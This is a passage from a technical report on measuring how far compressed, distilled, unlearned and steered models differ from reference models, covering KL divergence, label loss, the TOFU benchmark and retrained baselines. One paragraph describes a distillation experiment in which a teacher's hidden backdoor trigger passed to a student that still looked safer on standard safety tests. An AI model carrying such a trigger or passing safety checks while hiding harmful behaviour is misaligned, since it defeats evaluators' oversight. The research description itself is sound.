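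The reason is that AceReason developed much of its skill through reinforcement learning, but the labels came from an earlier stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for good ones. The data for that stage usually contains only problems, so Xin and colleagues used worked solutions from the earlier stage. Training on them as labels moved the model back towards how it had solved problems before reinforcement learning. The output-trained model was given the same solutions, but its target at every token was the fully trained original model's prediction.

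Adding newer text to the training data didn't solve the problem. The data for Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model, also included answers generated from the reinforcement learning problems, but training on labels still lowered its GPQA score from 71.6 to 66.0 percent. Training to match the original model's outputs raised the score to 72.7, close to the original model's 73.0.

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *DIAPASON* (Lomurno, Corti and colleagues, 2026), the original networks learned from ImageNet before being fine-tuned on the smaller Tiny-ImageNet. 8-bit quantization reduced the accuracy of one of them, ResNet-18, from 71.1 to 68.8 percent. Further training on Tiny-ImageNet labels alone lowered it to 65.2, but training on both the labels and the original network's outputs raised it to 70.9. The smaller dataset's labels may have overwritten some of what the network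 had learned from ImageNet. But both methods used a learning rate chosen for the combined one, which could explain part of the gap.

### When labels work just as well

The two methods performed about equally well on Nemotron Nano 12B v2 VL, a model that answers questions about images and had only one fine-tuning stage. Their scores were within 0.4 points of each other on the five tests scored in percent. Xin and colleagues attribute this partly to the simple training history. But quantization alone had lowered the model's scores by at most 1.1 points on these tests, so there was little accuracy to recover, and the result is weak evidence about harder cases.

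Lomurno and colleagues provide a better test. They retrained quantized networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images, using the same labels the originals had learned from. Across 12 combinations of network and precision, training on labels alone gave higher accuracy than training on outputs alone in seven and lower in five, and the difference never exceeded 1.4 points. A mixture of the two was best in six cases, labels alone in five and outputs alone in one.

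So labels can be as good a target as the original model's outputs when they cover what the original learned. Developers who download someone else's model often don't have such labels, but they can always run the model to get its outputs.

### Students that outperform their teachers

Matching the teacher more closely can also make a student less accurate. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 using only a teacher's outputs, and added varying numbers of artificial images to the training data. In self-distillation, where the teacher was a single network of the same design as the student, adding more images brought the student closer to the teacher but lowered its test accuracy. When the teacher was an ensemble that averaged the predictions of three networks, adding more images increased the student's agreement with the teacher and slightly improved its accuracy.

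This makes sense because a perfect copy has the same accuracy as its teacher, so a student that beats its teacher must have failed to copy it perfectly. In self-distillation, the student started out better than the teacher, so copying the teacher more closely lowered the student's accuracy. The ensemble was better than the student, so copying the ensemble more closely could help.

The same study has results for film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative, and for ImageNet photographs:

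| Task and teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Same top answer | KL(teacher ‖ student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, one network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 0.124 |
| Reviews, five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.052 |
| Photographs, one network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 0.217 |
| Photographs, five networks | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 0.142 |

Because a review has only two possible labels, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. The first student disagrees with its teacher on 13.5 percent of the reviews and is 1.0 point more accurate, so it must be right where the teacher is wrong on about 7.3 percent of them and wrong where the teacher is right on about 6.3 percent. These differences mostly cancel out, which leaves only a small gain in accuracy.

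Fidelity has value even when it doesn't improve accuracy. Among students distilled from ensembles, the one closest to its teacher was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. Calibration matters to someone who uses the model's probabilities to decide which answers a person should check.

### Why the students couldn't copy their teachers

In self-distillation, the student has enough capacity to copy the teacher perfectly, because it could have the same weights. Its fidelity was low because training didn't find them. Stanton and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 to copy another ResNet-20, and the student agreed with its teacher on only 79 percent of the training images after 300 passes through the data and 83 percent after 5,000.

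The student's initial weights made a large difference. A student that started from a mixture of 25 percent teacher weights and 75 percent random values still ended up far from the teacher, but one that started with 37.5 percent teacher weights reached nearly 100 percent agreement with it.

The 4-bit Llama Nemotron probably got within 0.004 nats of its original because a quantized model starts as a rounded copy of its teacher, which leaves little difference for training to correct. A developer who distills into a new, smaller network shouldn't expect to get as close.

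### An independent teacher as a control

Stanton and colleagues wanted to separate copying from the agreement that any two accurate models would show, so they independently trained a second teacher and distilled another student from it in the same way. They then measured how often this second student agreed with the first teacher, which had not been used to train it.

Suppose the first teacher's own student agrees with it on 85 percent of the test images and the other student agrees with it on 82 percent. Then only 3 points of the agreement are specific to copying that teacher. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the other student often agreed with the teacher nearly as much as the teacher's student did. Much of the apparent fidelity came from the teacher and its student both being accurate.

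The NVIDIA comparison has a partial control of this kind. The label-trained and output-trained models started from the same original model and were trained on the same dataset, so the difference between 0.311 and 0.004 nats comes from the training method rather than general ability.

### Fidelity and performance in language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for the same relationship in language models. They distilled students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from larger Qwen and Llama models and tested them on 19 sets of reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Distillation helped the smallest students most, improving their average performance by up to about 10 percent.

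Students that agreed more with their teachers generally did not perform better. On eight commonsense tests, the rank correlation between student performance and agreement on the final answer ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and was never statistically significant. On all six mathematics tests the correlation was negative, and it was significant for MultiArith (−0.63) and SVAMP (−0.37). The similarity between the students' and teachers' written reasoning did not correlate significantly with performance on any test.

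These results are weaker evidence against fidelity than they may seem. The study measured agreement by matching final answers, and reasoning similarity by BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, so two correct solutions in different words can get a low BLEU score. The correlations also combine students of different sizes. Larger students performed better but had lower agreement, so a negative correlation might reflect size rather than harm from copying.

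The teacher's outputs did matter. When Ramesh and colleagues added a lot of random noise to the logits of a 3-billion-parameter teacher, the mathematics score of its 0.5-billion-parameter student fell from 55.9 to 5.9 percent. Using a teacher that had not been fine-tuned for the task lowered student performance by up to 40 percent.

But a better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen did best with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, not the 14-billion one. In the NVIDIA study, a quantized 9-billion-parameter model scored 71.5 percent on AIME25 when it learned from the original model and 69.8 percent when it learned from a related 12-billion-parameter model. Xin and colleagues suggest that adapting to a different model's outputs takes more data. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for a 9-billion-parameter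 student learning to solve programming problems. Two teachers scored 35.0 and 30.4 on the FrontierCS benchmark, yet both lowered the student's score.

### Teachers whose errors should not be copied

Distillation treats every difference from the teacher as an error, even where the teacher is wrong. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared the probabilities that teachers gave to correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. On some tasks, the teachers gave the incorrect solution the higher probability over half the time. Doubling the teacher's size reduced that rate by only a few percentage points.

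Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an extreme case in which the teacher is much weaker than the student. They were interested in how people might supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are, so they used small models as stand-ins for the human supervisors. At OpenAI, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those imperfect labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their main score was

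performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A student with 75 percent accuracy has recovered half the gap if its supervisor has 60 percent and the ceiling is 90.

The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was comparable to GPT-2. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

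They also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that is always right agrees with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right, so a student that agrees more often than that must be copying some errors. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the correct labels often rose at first and then fell within the first pass through the training data, even as it fit the supervisor's labels more closely.

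One remedy was an extra loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they differ from the supervisor's labels. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It also reduced agreement with the supervisor, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. But with smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and Burns and colleagues found no method that worked in every setting.

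### When disagreement measures improvement

Later theoretical work tried to explain why a student can outperform the teacher it imitates. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations: the student has more capacity than the teacher, its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or training stops before the student absorbs all the teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes related work in which the student improves because it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes.

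*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. An invented example with squared errors shows how this is possible. Two questions ask for the same number in different words, and the correct answer to both is 6. The weak teacher answers 5 and 9. The student always gives the same answer to both questions, so its closest match to the teacher is 7 and 7.

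| | Answers | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 5 and 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Student | 7 and 7 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The squared disagreement between the teacher and the student is 4 + 4 = 8, which is also how much the error fell. The two amounts are equal because the correct answers are among those the student can give. If the questions were different and the correct answers were 5 and 9, the same disagreement of 8 would all be error that the student added. The distance between two models can therefore measure an improvement only if there is an independent reason to trust the student's assumptions over the teacher's answers.

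More recent methods try to avoid copying the teacher's errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of correct labels to train a network that predicts which of the weak teacher's labels are reliable, then trains the student only on those. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that directly imitating weaker models can damage abilities a strong student already has. It instead applies the difference between a better and a worse model to the student's own base model, which creates a teacher close to the student.

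A teacher can also pass on behavior that ordinary tests miss. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Luo and colleagues gave a teacher a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it behave harmfully when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The student learned the backdoor from training prompts that included the trigger, but it became better at refusing harmful requests when the trigger was absent, so a standard safety test would have shown an improvement. This was a deliberate attack using manipulated prompts, so it doesn't show that such behavior appears by itself in normal distillation.

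### Scoring a model on its own training objective

NVIDIA's output-trained model learned by minimizing KL divergence, so its low divergence of 0.004 nats isn't surprising. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed two scores for how closely a compressed BERT language model matches the original. Label loyalty is top-answer agreement, and probability loyalty is one minus the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They likewise noted that methods trained with a distillation loss naturally have an advantage in probability loyalty.

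The same objection applies to label loss. The label-trained Llama Nemotron matched the original's label loss of 0.408, but it had been trained to reduce that loss. Each model did best on the score it was trained for, so we can't tell from either score which model is better.

One answer is to use scores that neither method optimized directly. Xu and colleagues quantized BERT to 8 bits and then trained it further on a test of whether one sentence follows from another:

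| Version | Accuracy | Label loyalty | Probability loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Quantized only | 80.7 | 89.6 | 80.8 |
| Then trained on labels | 82.9 | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Then trained on the original's outputs | 84.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 |

Training on outputs gave the best probability loyalty, as expected, but it also gave the best accuracy, even though that stage of training used no labels. Training on labels raised accuracy by 2.2 points but barely changed label loyalty, so the model became more accurate without becoming noticeably more like the original.

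The advantage doesn't always extend to accuracy. Among BERT models with half the original's layers, the one trained purely on KL divergence had a probability loyalty of 89.5 and an accuracy of 81.1. TinyBERT, which was also trained to match the original's internal layers, had a lower probability loyalty, 88.4, but a higher accuracy, 82.7.

Another answer is to test the model on a domain absent from its training. Xin and colleagues trained the quantized AceReason on the original's outputs using only programming text, and it reached 62.0 percent on AIME25, the same as when they used both programming and mathematics text. Trained only on mathematics, it scored 53.1 on the programming test, compared with 53.3 when trained on both. The model can't have got these scores just by memorizing the original's outputs on similar problems. However, programming and mathematics may share many reasoning steps,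 so a test on a more distant domain, such as translation or medical questions, would be more convincing.

The choice of text still matters. After training on random tokens, AceReason scored 60.0 on AIME25, slightly better than with quantization alone, but it did slightly worse on the other two tests. Nemotron 3 Nano's AIME25 score fell from 85.0 before any retraining to 82.7 after training only on answers generated from reinforcement learning problems. Xin and colleagues also took the ten versions with the lowest validation loss and chose the one with the best average benchmark score, which probably makes the reported results slightly too favorable.

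These cross-domain results are benchmark scores, so they show that the model kept its accuracy in mathematics, but not that its outputs there stayed close to the original's. Checking that would require measuring the divergence on mathematics too, and it would also help to include solutions the quantized model wrote itself. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains that the usual training with teacher forcing compares the two models on text from a fixed collection, which may be quite different from what the quantized model writes after an early mistake.

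## Unlearning: why neither reference is enough on the forget set

In unlearning, researchers divide the training data into a forget set, the examples whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, which is everything else. The modified model should behave much like the original on the retain set. Its behavior on the forget set should change, but it is hard to know by how much.

A high divergence from the original model on the forget set shows that the outputs changed, but a model that had broken down completely would also have a high divergence. Label loss doesn't provide a target either. It grows without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero, so a method that maximizes it has no natural place to stop.

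### One forgotten answer in three models

Suppose a model learned a private person's birthplace from a single document and gives the right city a probability of 0.9. A model retrained from scratch without that document gives it 0.05, because the city is a reasonable guess for someone with that name. An unlearning method lowers the original model's probability to one in a million. In all three models, the other tokens have the same probabilities relative to one another.

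| Model | Probability of the answer | Label loss | KL from the original | KL from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 | 1.99 |
| Retrained | 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.38 | 0 |
| Over-unlearned | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 12.1 | 0.49 |

A team looking for the highest loss, or the greatest distance from the original, would choose the over-unlearned model. Only the last column, which puts the retrained model first in the KL formula, shows that the method went past the target. It also shows that the method brought the model closer to the retrained model, from 1.99 nats away to 0.49.

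Overshooting can reveal what the developer wanted to remove. A model that never saw the document would spread its probability over several plausible cities. If the modified model gives a dozen such cities a few percent each, and one equally plausible city almost nothing, that city is probably the one in the document. Someone who can't see the probabilities could ask the question 100 times and look for a plausible city that never comes up. The retrained model would name the right city about five times, with only a 0.6 percent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of never naming it. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to accuracy, treating a score below the retrained model's on the forget set as a detectable difference.

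### What a retrained model still gets right

The retrained model can be surprisingly accurate on the forget set. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues trained an image classifier on 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and chose 5,000 of them at random to forget. A classifier retrained without those 5,000 still got 86.3 percent of them right, about the same as its 85.9 percent on test images, because it had learned what cats and ships look like from the other pictures.

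Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers use "unlearning" for two goals. Untraining removes only the influence of particular examples, as when a patient asks a hospital to delete a record. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes a whole concept or behavior, of which the forget set is only a sample. Their example is a dataset of shapes with a forget set of two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognizes the circles, because other circles remain in the data, but it no longer recognizes the star. After unlearning "circles and stars", it recognizes neither.

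Untraining and unlearning need different retrained models. For untraining, the developer leaves out only the forget set, but unlearning requires leaving out every example of the concept, including those nobody has listed, and the forget set alone doesn't determine which examples those are. The two models are the same if the forget set contains every example, as it does in most experiments where researchers remove an entire class from an image classifier. In those experiments, the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set is zero.

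Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, turned the comparison with a retrained model into a simple score for models that answer questions about pictures:

distance = |difference in forget accuracy| + |difference in retain accuracy|

On the MMBench benchmark, the original LLaVA model answered 99 percent of the forget questions and 95 percent of the retain questions correctly, while the retrained model scored 81 and 96 percent. The original is therefore at a distance of 0.19 from the retrained model. A modified model that got every forget question wrong and matched the retrained model on the rest would be at 0.81, so by this score, leaving the original unchanged would have been much better.

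Khan and colleagues then produced 234 unlearned models with six methods and three learning rates. In the 170 models that kept a retain accuracy of at least 70 percent, lower forget accuracy generally meant a smaller distance from the retrained model (rank correlation +0.47). In the other 64, which unlearning had badly damaged, lower forget accuracy almost always meant a greater distance (−0.88 to −0.99). For LLaVA, training on random wrong answers gave the lowest forget accuracy at every learning rate, but at the highest rate it left the model farthest from the retrained one.

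The retrained model also shows whether there was anything to forget. Khan and colleagues dropped another benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, because the original model answered only 18.9 percent of its forget questions correctly and the retrained model answered 6.2 percent. With about 100 questions, differences between methods within that range would be about as large as the sampling error. They also found that MMBench's 4,377 rows contain only 1,175 distinct questions. A random split therefore leaves copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set, so the "retrained" model would have been trained on them.

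### Two penalties for the retain set

Most unlearning methods combine a loss that causes forgetting with a penalty that protects everything else. The penalty can use either of this report's two references. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried both in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), an early benchmark. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all of them, and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. The models couldn't have learned about these authors anywhere else, and retraining took little compute because it only meant repeating the fine-tuning without the forgotten authors.

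Two of their baseline methods differ only in the penalty:

gradient difference: loss = −(label loss on forget set) + (label loss on retain set)

KL minimization: loss = −(label loss on forget set) + (KL(original ‖ modified) on retain set)

The label-loss penalty protects only the correct answers in the retain set. The KL penalty needs no labels, but it protects the original model's whole distribution, including its mistakes. Its gradient is also zero at the original model, so it can't counteract a change until the model has already moved.

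The KL penalty can also preserve traces of the forgotten data. Suppose a retain question asks which writer influenced a certain novelist. The original model gives the correct name a probability of 0.6 and gives 0.2 to a forgotten author, who appears in its training data only in the forget set. A retrained model would give the forgotten author 0.01. If the modified model lowers that author's probability from 0.2 to 0.01 and scales up the other tokens in proportion, the label loss falls by 0.21 nats, but the KL divergence from the original rises by 0.43. Removing this trace therefore lowers the retain loss in gradient difference but raises it in KL minimization.

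The label-loss penalty isn't safe either, because it would reward the same cut if the second name belonged to a retained author and the retrained model would still assign that name a high probability. It only rewards probability on the correct answer, so it can't distinguish a trace of the forget set from ordinary uncertainty. The ideal penalty would be the KL divergence from the retrained model, but computing it requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

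In Maini and colleagues' experiments, neither penalty protected the models well enough. All four baseline methods made the models worse at tasks they should still have done well. After two passes of KL minimization, Llama 2 answered a question about an author's future plans with a sentence that ended in "running running running". When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 5 percent of the invented authors, the model's answers about the remaining ones deteriorated sharply, its answers about real authors less so, and its knowledge of general facts hardly at all.

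A test of what a model has kept should therefore include material close to the forget set. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues built such a test by matching each forgotten picture with the retain-set picture of the same class that the original model represented most similarly. As with compression, average accuracy can hide damage to this small group of similar pictures.

### TOFU's forget-quality test

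To judge forgetting, Maini and colleagues compare each modified model with the retrained one on a score they call the truth ratio. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same style. If the correct answer is that an author mainly writes historical fiction, a wrong one might name romance instead. Then

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the paraphrased correct answer

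after an adjustment for length. A ratio of 0.2 means that the model considers the true answer five times as likely as a typical false one. They use a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have raised the probability of one exact wording. The ratio can therefore expose a model that no longer recites the answer but still favors the truth.

The tester computes the ratio for every forget question in both models, giving two lists. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap, across all values, between the shares of the two lists that lie below a value. Forget quality is the p-value of that gap. A low value means the lists differ by more than chance would explain, so the model still behaves differently from one that never saw the authors. Comparing the original Llama 2 with the retrained one on the 20 authors to be forgotten gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

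Because the reference is a retrained model, overshooting lowers the score just as incomplete forgetting does. But as with the accuracy tests for compressed models, a high p-value doesn't prove that the two models are the same. With 2 forgotten authors, and so 40 questions, a largest gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.40. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the same gap gives 0.0000002. So we can't compare forget quality across forget sets of different sizes, and a pass on the smallest set is weak evidence that the model matches the retrained one.

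Passing the test is also evidence only about the truth ratio. When Maini and colleagues had models unlearn 5 percent of the authors, several reached a high forget quality, but their general performance dropped badly. On the 1 percent set, performance held up better, but no baseline reached a forget quality above 0.05, even after ten passes through the data.

Later methods did much better. A method in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reached a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1 percent set. On the larger sets, it also came closest to the retrained model in how much of the correct answers' wording it reproduced. The older methods scored far below the retrained model there because their answers were mostly nonsense, which is another form of overshooting. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that replacing the loss-maximizing term in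 gradient difference with a different forgetting loss largely prevented the damage to general performance. So much of the trouble in the 2024 baselines probably came from the loss-maximizing term, which has no stopping point, rather than from the choice of penalty. In late 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) described TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

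### Ten retrained models instead of one

Two models retrained on the same data differ if they start from different random weights or see the examples in a different order. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore count unlearning as successful if running the method many times gives the same distribution of models as retraining many times. The variation among retrained models provides a noise floor, but measuring it takes a lot of compute. Maini and colleagues mention a 2023 competition whose guidelines called for more than 500 copies of a model, a number that Maini and colleagues considered infeasible for language models.

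In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) removed one class from a CIFAR-10 classifier and compared the results with only ten classifiers retrained without that class. They compared the networks' internal features using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images and equals 1 if the arrangements match. The last column of this table shows the average CKA with the ten retrained models on pictures of the forgotten class. SCRUB, Amnesiac, SSD and POUR-P are unlearning methods.

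| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | CKA with retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.58 |
| An eleventh retrained model | 0% | 98.7% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.52 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.09 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.60 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.63 |

All four methods nearly matched retraining in accuracy, but their similarities to the retrained models fell well below the range of about 0.78 to 0.84 that the ten retrained models had with one another. SCRUB, which trains a model to differ from the original on the forget set and match it elsewhere, produced a model less like the retrained ones than the original was. The eleventh retrained model fell inside the range, as it should. Yong and colleagues take a result outside the range to show a difference from retraining, but they don't take one inside it as proof that the model has forgotten.

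A difference in features doesn't by itself mean that the forgotten knowledge is still there. To test whether it was, Yong and colleagues trained the models further on five pictures of the forgotten class and counted the passes they needed to recognize 90 percent of its test images. Seven of the ten retrained models reached that level, after 44 to 48 passes. SSD needed 25 to 35 and kept more of its accuracy on the other classes, so it had probably retained something useful. SCRUB took only 4 or 5 passes, but by then it got every picture of the other classes wrong. The Amnesiac model, whose features were among the least like the retrained models', didn't recover in any of three runs. So a model can be far from the retrained reference and still resist relearning.

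### Zero accuracy with the features intact

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, used linear probes to look for leftover knowledge. They froze each unlearned image classifier and replaced its last layer with a new one trained on the frozen features, using labels for all classes, including the forgotten one. The table shows accuracy on one forgotten class.

| Model | CIFAR-10, normal output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, probe |
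|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained | 0% | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 67.2% |

Probe accuracy, like the model's own accuracy, has to be compared with the retrained model's. The random-labels method, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, reduced accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero, yet a probe recovered almost all of it, reaching 92.5 percent. A probe also reached 77.4 percent on the retrained model, which had never seen the class, because features that a network learns for some classes can help to recognize others, and the probe is given labeled examples of the missing class. Only the 15-point difference suggests that information survived. Under probing, SCRUB and NegGrad+ scored below the retrained model on both datasets, and random labels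 did so on CIFAR-100.

Another experiment by Gao and colleagues gives stronger evidence against relying on outputs. They applied the same unlearning methods to only the last layer, which leaves the features beneath it unchanged. With random labels, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to zero, and accuracy on the other classes was slightly higher than when the whole network could change (93.4 instead of 92.9 percent). A test of forget and retain accuracy would therefore slightly favor the version that had erased nothing from its features.

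Gao and colleagues also tied each class's weights in the last layer to the average features of that class, so that the method couldn't succeed by changing the last layer alone. One version lowered probe accuracy on the CIFAR-10 class to 31 percent. They consider it an advantage that such methods can push probe accuracy below the retrained model's. This is again over-forgetting when the goal is to delete a person's data. But it may be what is needed to make a dangerous subject hard to relearn, in which case the retrained model is the wrong target.

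Larger experiments also show that similar accuracy doesn't imply similar features. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 classes from an ImageNet classifier. Some methods came close to the retrained model's accuracy, but every unlearned model's features were more similar to the original's than to the retrained model's, and comparing features changed the ranking of the methods. Some of this is unsurprising, since an unlearned model starts from the original's weights and a retrained one starts from scratch.

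Khan and colleagues partly avoided that problem by asking whether unlearning had brought each model closer to the retrained one than the original was. Of the 170 models with good retain accuracy, 132 had moved closer in forget and retain accuracy, but 159 had moved farther away in their internal activations. Almost any additional training could move the activations away, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, so the greater distance is weak evidence that knowledge remains.

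Their test of recovery is more direct. They trained a LLaVA model on questions with the answer options in several orders, so that it had to learn the content, not just a letter. They then unlearned the questions in the original order. On the ScienceQA benchmark, when an unlearned model got a forgotten question wrong in the original order, it answered correctly in every other order 25 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the retrained model. On MMBench the figures were 9 and 7 percent, so the knowledge doesn't always survive unlearning.

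### When nobody can retrain the model

All these comparisons need a retrained model, and the developer of a frontier language model can't afford to retrain for every deletion request. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) adds that, for current language models, revisiting even a small part of the retain set is prohibitively expensive. Developers therefore often use methods that need only the forget set.

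Yu and colleagues show that such methods can't reliably reach the retrained model if training happened in stages. They fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same four datasets, changing only when the forget set came. Without the forget set, the other three datasets come in the same order every time, so every copy has the same retrained model as its target. But the same unlearning procedure gave very different results. With gradient ascent on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the average log probability of the forgotten responses fell by 7.9 if the model had learned them first and by only 0.18 if it had learned them last. The effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy also varied by more than 20 percent. A method that doesn't use the training history can't correct for this. The result doesn't cover methods that also use retain data, such as TOFU's two penalties.

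Checking the outcome also raises a privacy problem. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, point out that most methods require an organization to keep the personal data until the unlearning is finished, and the data could leak in the meantime. They instead save the gradient of the loss on all the training data, subtract the gradient on the retain set, and use the difference in place of the deleted examples. But to evaluate the method, they still measure accuracy on the forget set and compare it with a retrained model's, so anyone repeating that check would need both the forget set and a retrained model.

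### Substitutes for the retrained model

The most common substitute is to fine-tune a model on some new facts, unlearn part of them, and compare the result with a model that never learned that part. TOFU does this, as do Khan and colleagues' experiments. This test can show that a method fails, but success may not carry over to the real task, because, as Khan and colleagues note, knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, which may have appeared in thousands of documents. Settings may not carry over either. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, most methods barely changed two of the models at the lowest learning rate, but two of the methods wrecked a third model.

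Membership inference avoids retraining by comparing the forget set with similar examples that the model has never seen. The tester uses a simple classifier, the attack, to try to tell the two groups apart from the model's confidence, and takes failure as a sign of forgetting. In Khan and colleagues' results, the attack's score had no clear relationship with the distance from the retrained model. On one benchmark the attack did better against the retrained model (0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance) than against the original (0.01), so judged by this score, the original had forgotten more. The forget set and the unseen examples may have differed in difficulty. Yong and colleagues' attack score was 26 percent for the retrained model and between 4 and 5 percent for two of the unlearning methods, which seem to have overshot. Newatia and colleagues handle this by measuring the gap between the modified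 model's score and the retrained model's, but that requires retraining.

Another option is to choose a target that needs no training at all. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, push the model's predictions towards a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of V tokens,

KL(modified ‖ uniform) = ln V − entropy of the modified model's distribution

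so the method only has to raise the entropy. Unlike label loss, this target has a definite end point. They apply it to text the model generates itself, while continuing to train the model on the one subject it should keep, such as medicine. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama, this cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) from 52.5 percent to zero. Medical multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 36.7 to 36.1 percent.

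That is a good result for a narrow medical assistant, but it is little evidence of whether the model resembles one that never learned the removed material. A retrained model would still write fluent sentences and make sensible guesses. A uniform distribution over 128,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 0.000008, so the birthplace to which the retrained model assigns a 5 percent probability would become more than 6,000 times less likely. The method removes harmless abilities along with harmful ones. Uniform outputs are gibberish, so Sasaki and colleagues detect them and return a fixed refusal instead.

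Maini and colleagues' preference-optimization baseline trains the model to answer questions about the forget set with phrases such as "I do not know the answer". Users may well prefer that to gibberish or a confident invention. But if the model declines to discuss one obscure person and guesses freely about others like them, it reveals whose data its developer tried to remove. The refusal also doesn't show whether the information is still in the weights.

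## Steering: separating the intended effect from the side effects

As a model processes a token, each layer passes on a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A developer steers the model by adding a vector to these numbers, often at a single layer:

steered activations = activations + α v

The vector v sets the direction of the push, and the strength α sets its size. A common way to find v is to run the model on texts that show the desired behavior and on texts that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. This vector is called the mean difference. Varying α gives a series of modified models from a single vector, with the original model at α = 0.

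A developer needs two scores for each steering intervention, one for the intended effect and one for side effects. Steering is supposed to change the target behavior, so distance from the original model can't measure success there. Someone has to supply labels instead, such as which answers are true. On unrelated text, the developer usually wants no change at all, so divergence from the original model is a natural measure of side effects.

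### Both scores on web text

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, reported both kinds of score for an early method of making Meta's first LLaMA models more truthful. They trained a simple classifier for each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to tell true answers from false ones using the head's activations. The best classifier was right 83.3 percent of the time. They then steered only the heads with the most accurate classifiers, pushing each head's activations from the average for false answers towards the average for true ones.

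The target test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment", so the main score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. As Li and colleagues increased the steering strength, this score rose and then fell.

For side effects, they measured label loss and KL divergence on a collection of web pages. They list the label loss before and after steering but don't compare its change with the KL. Subtracting their figures gives the third column here:

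| Model and change | Truthfulness score | Change in label loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
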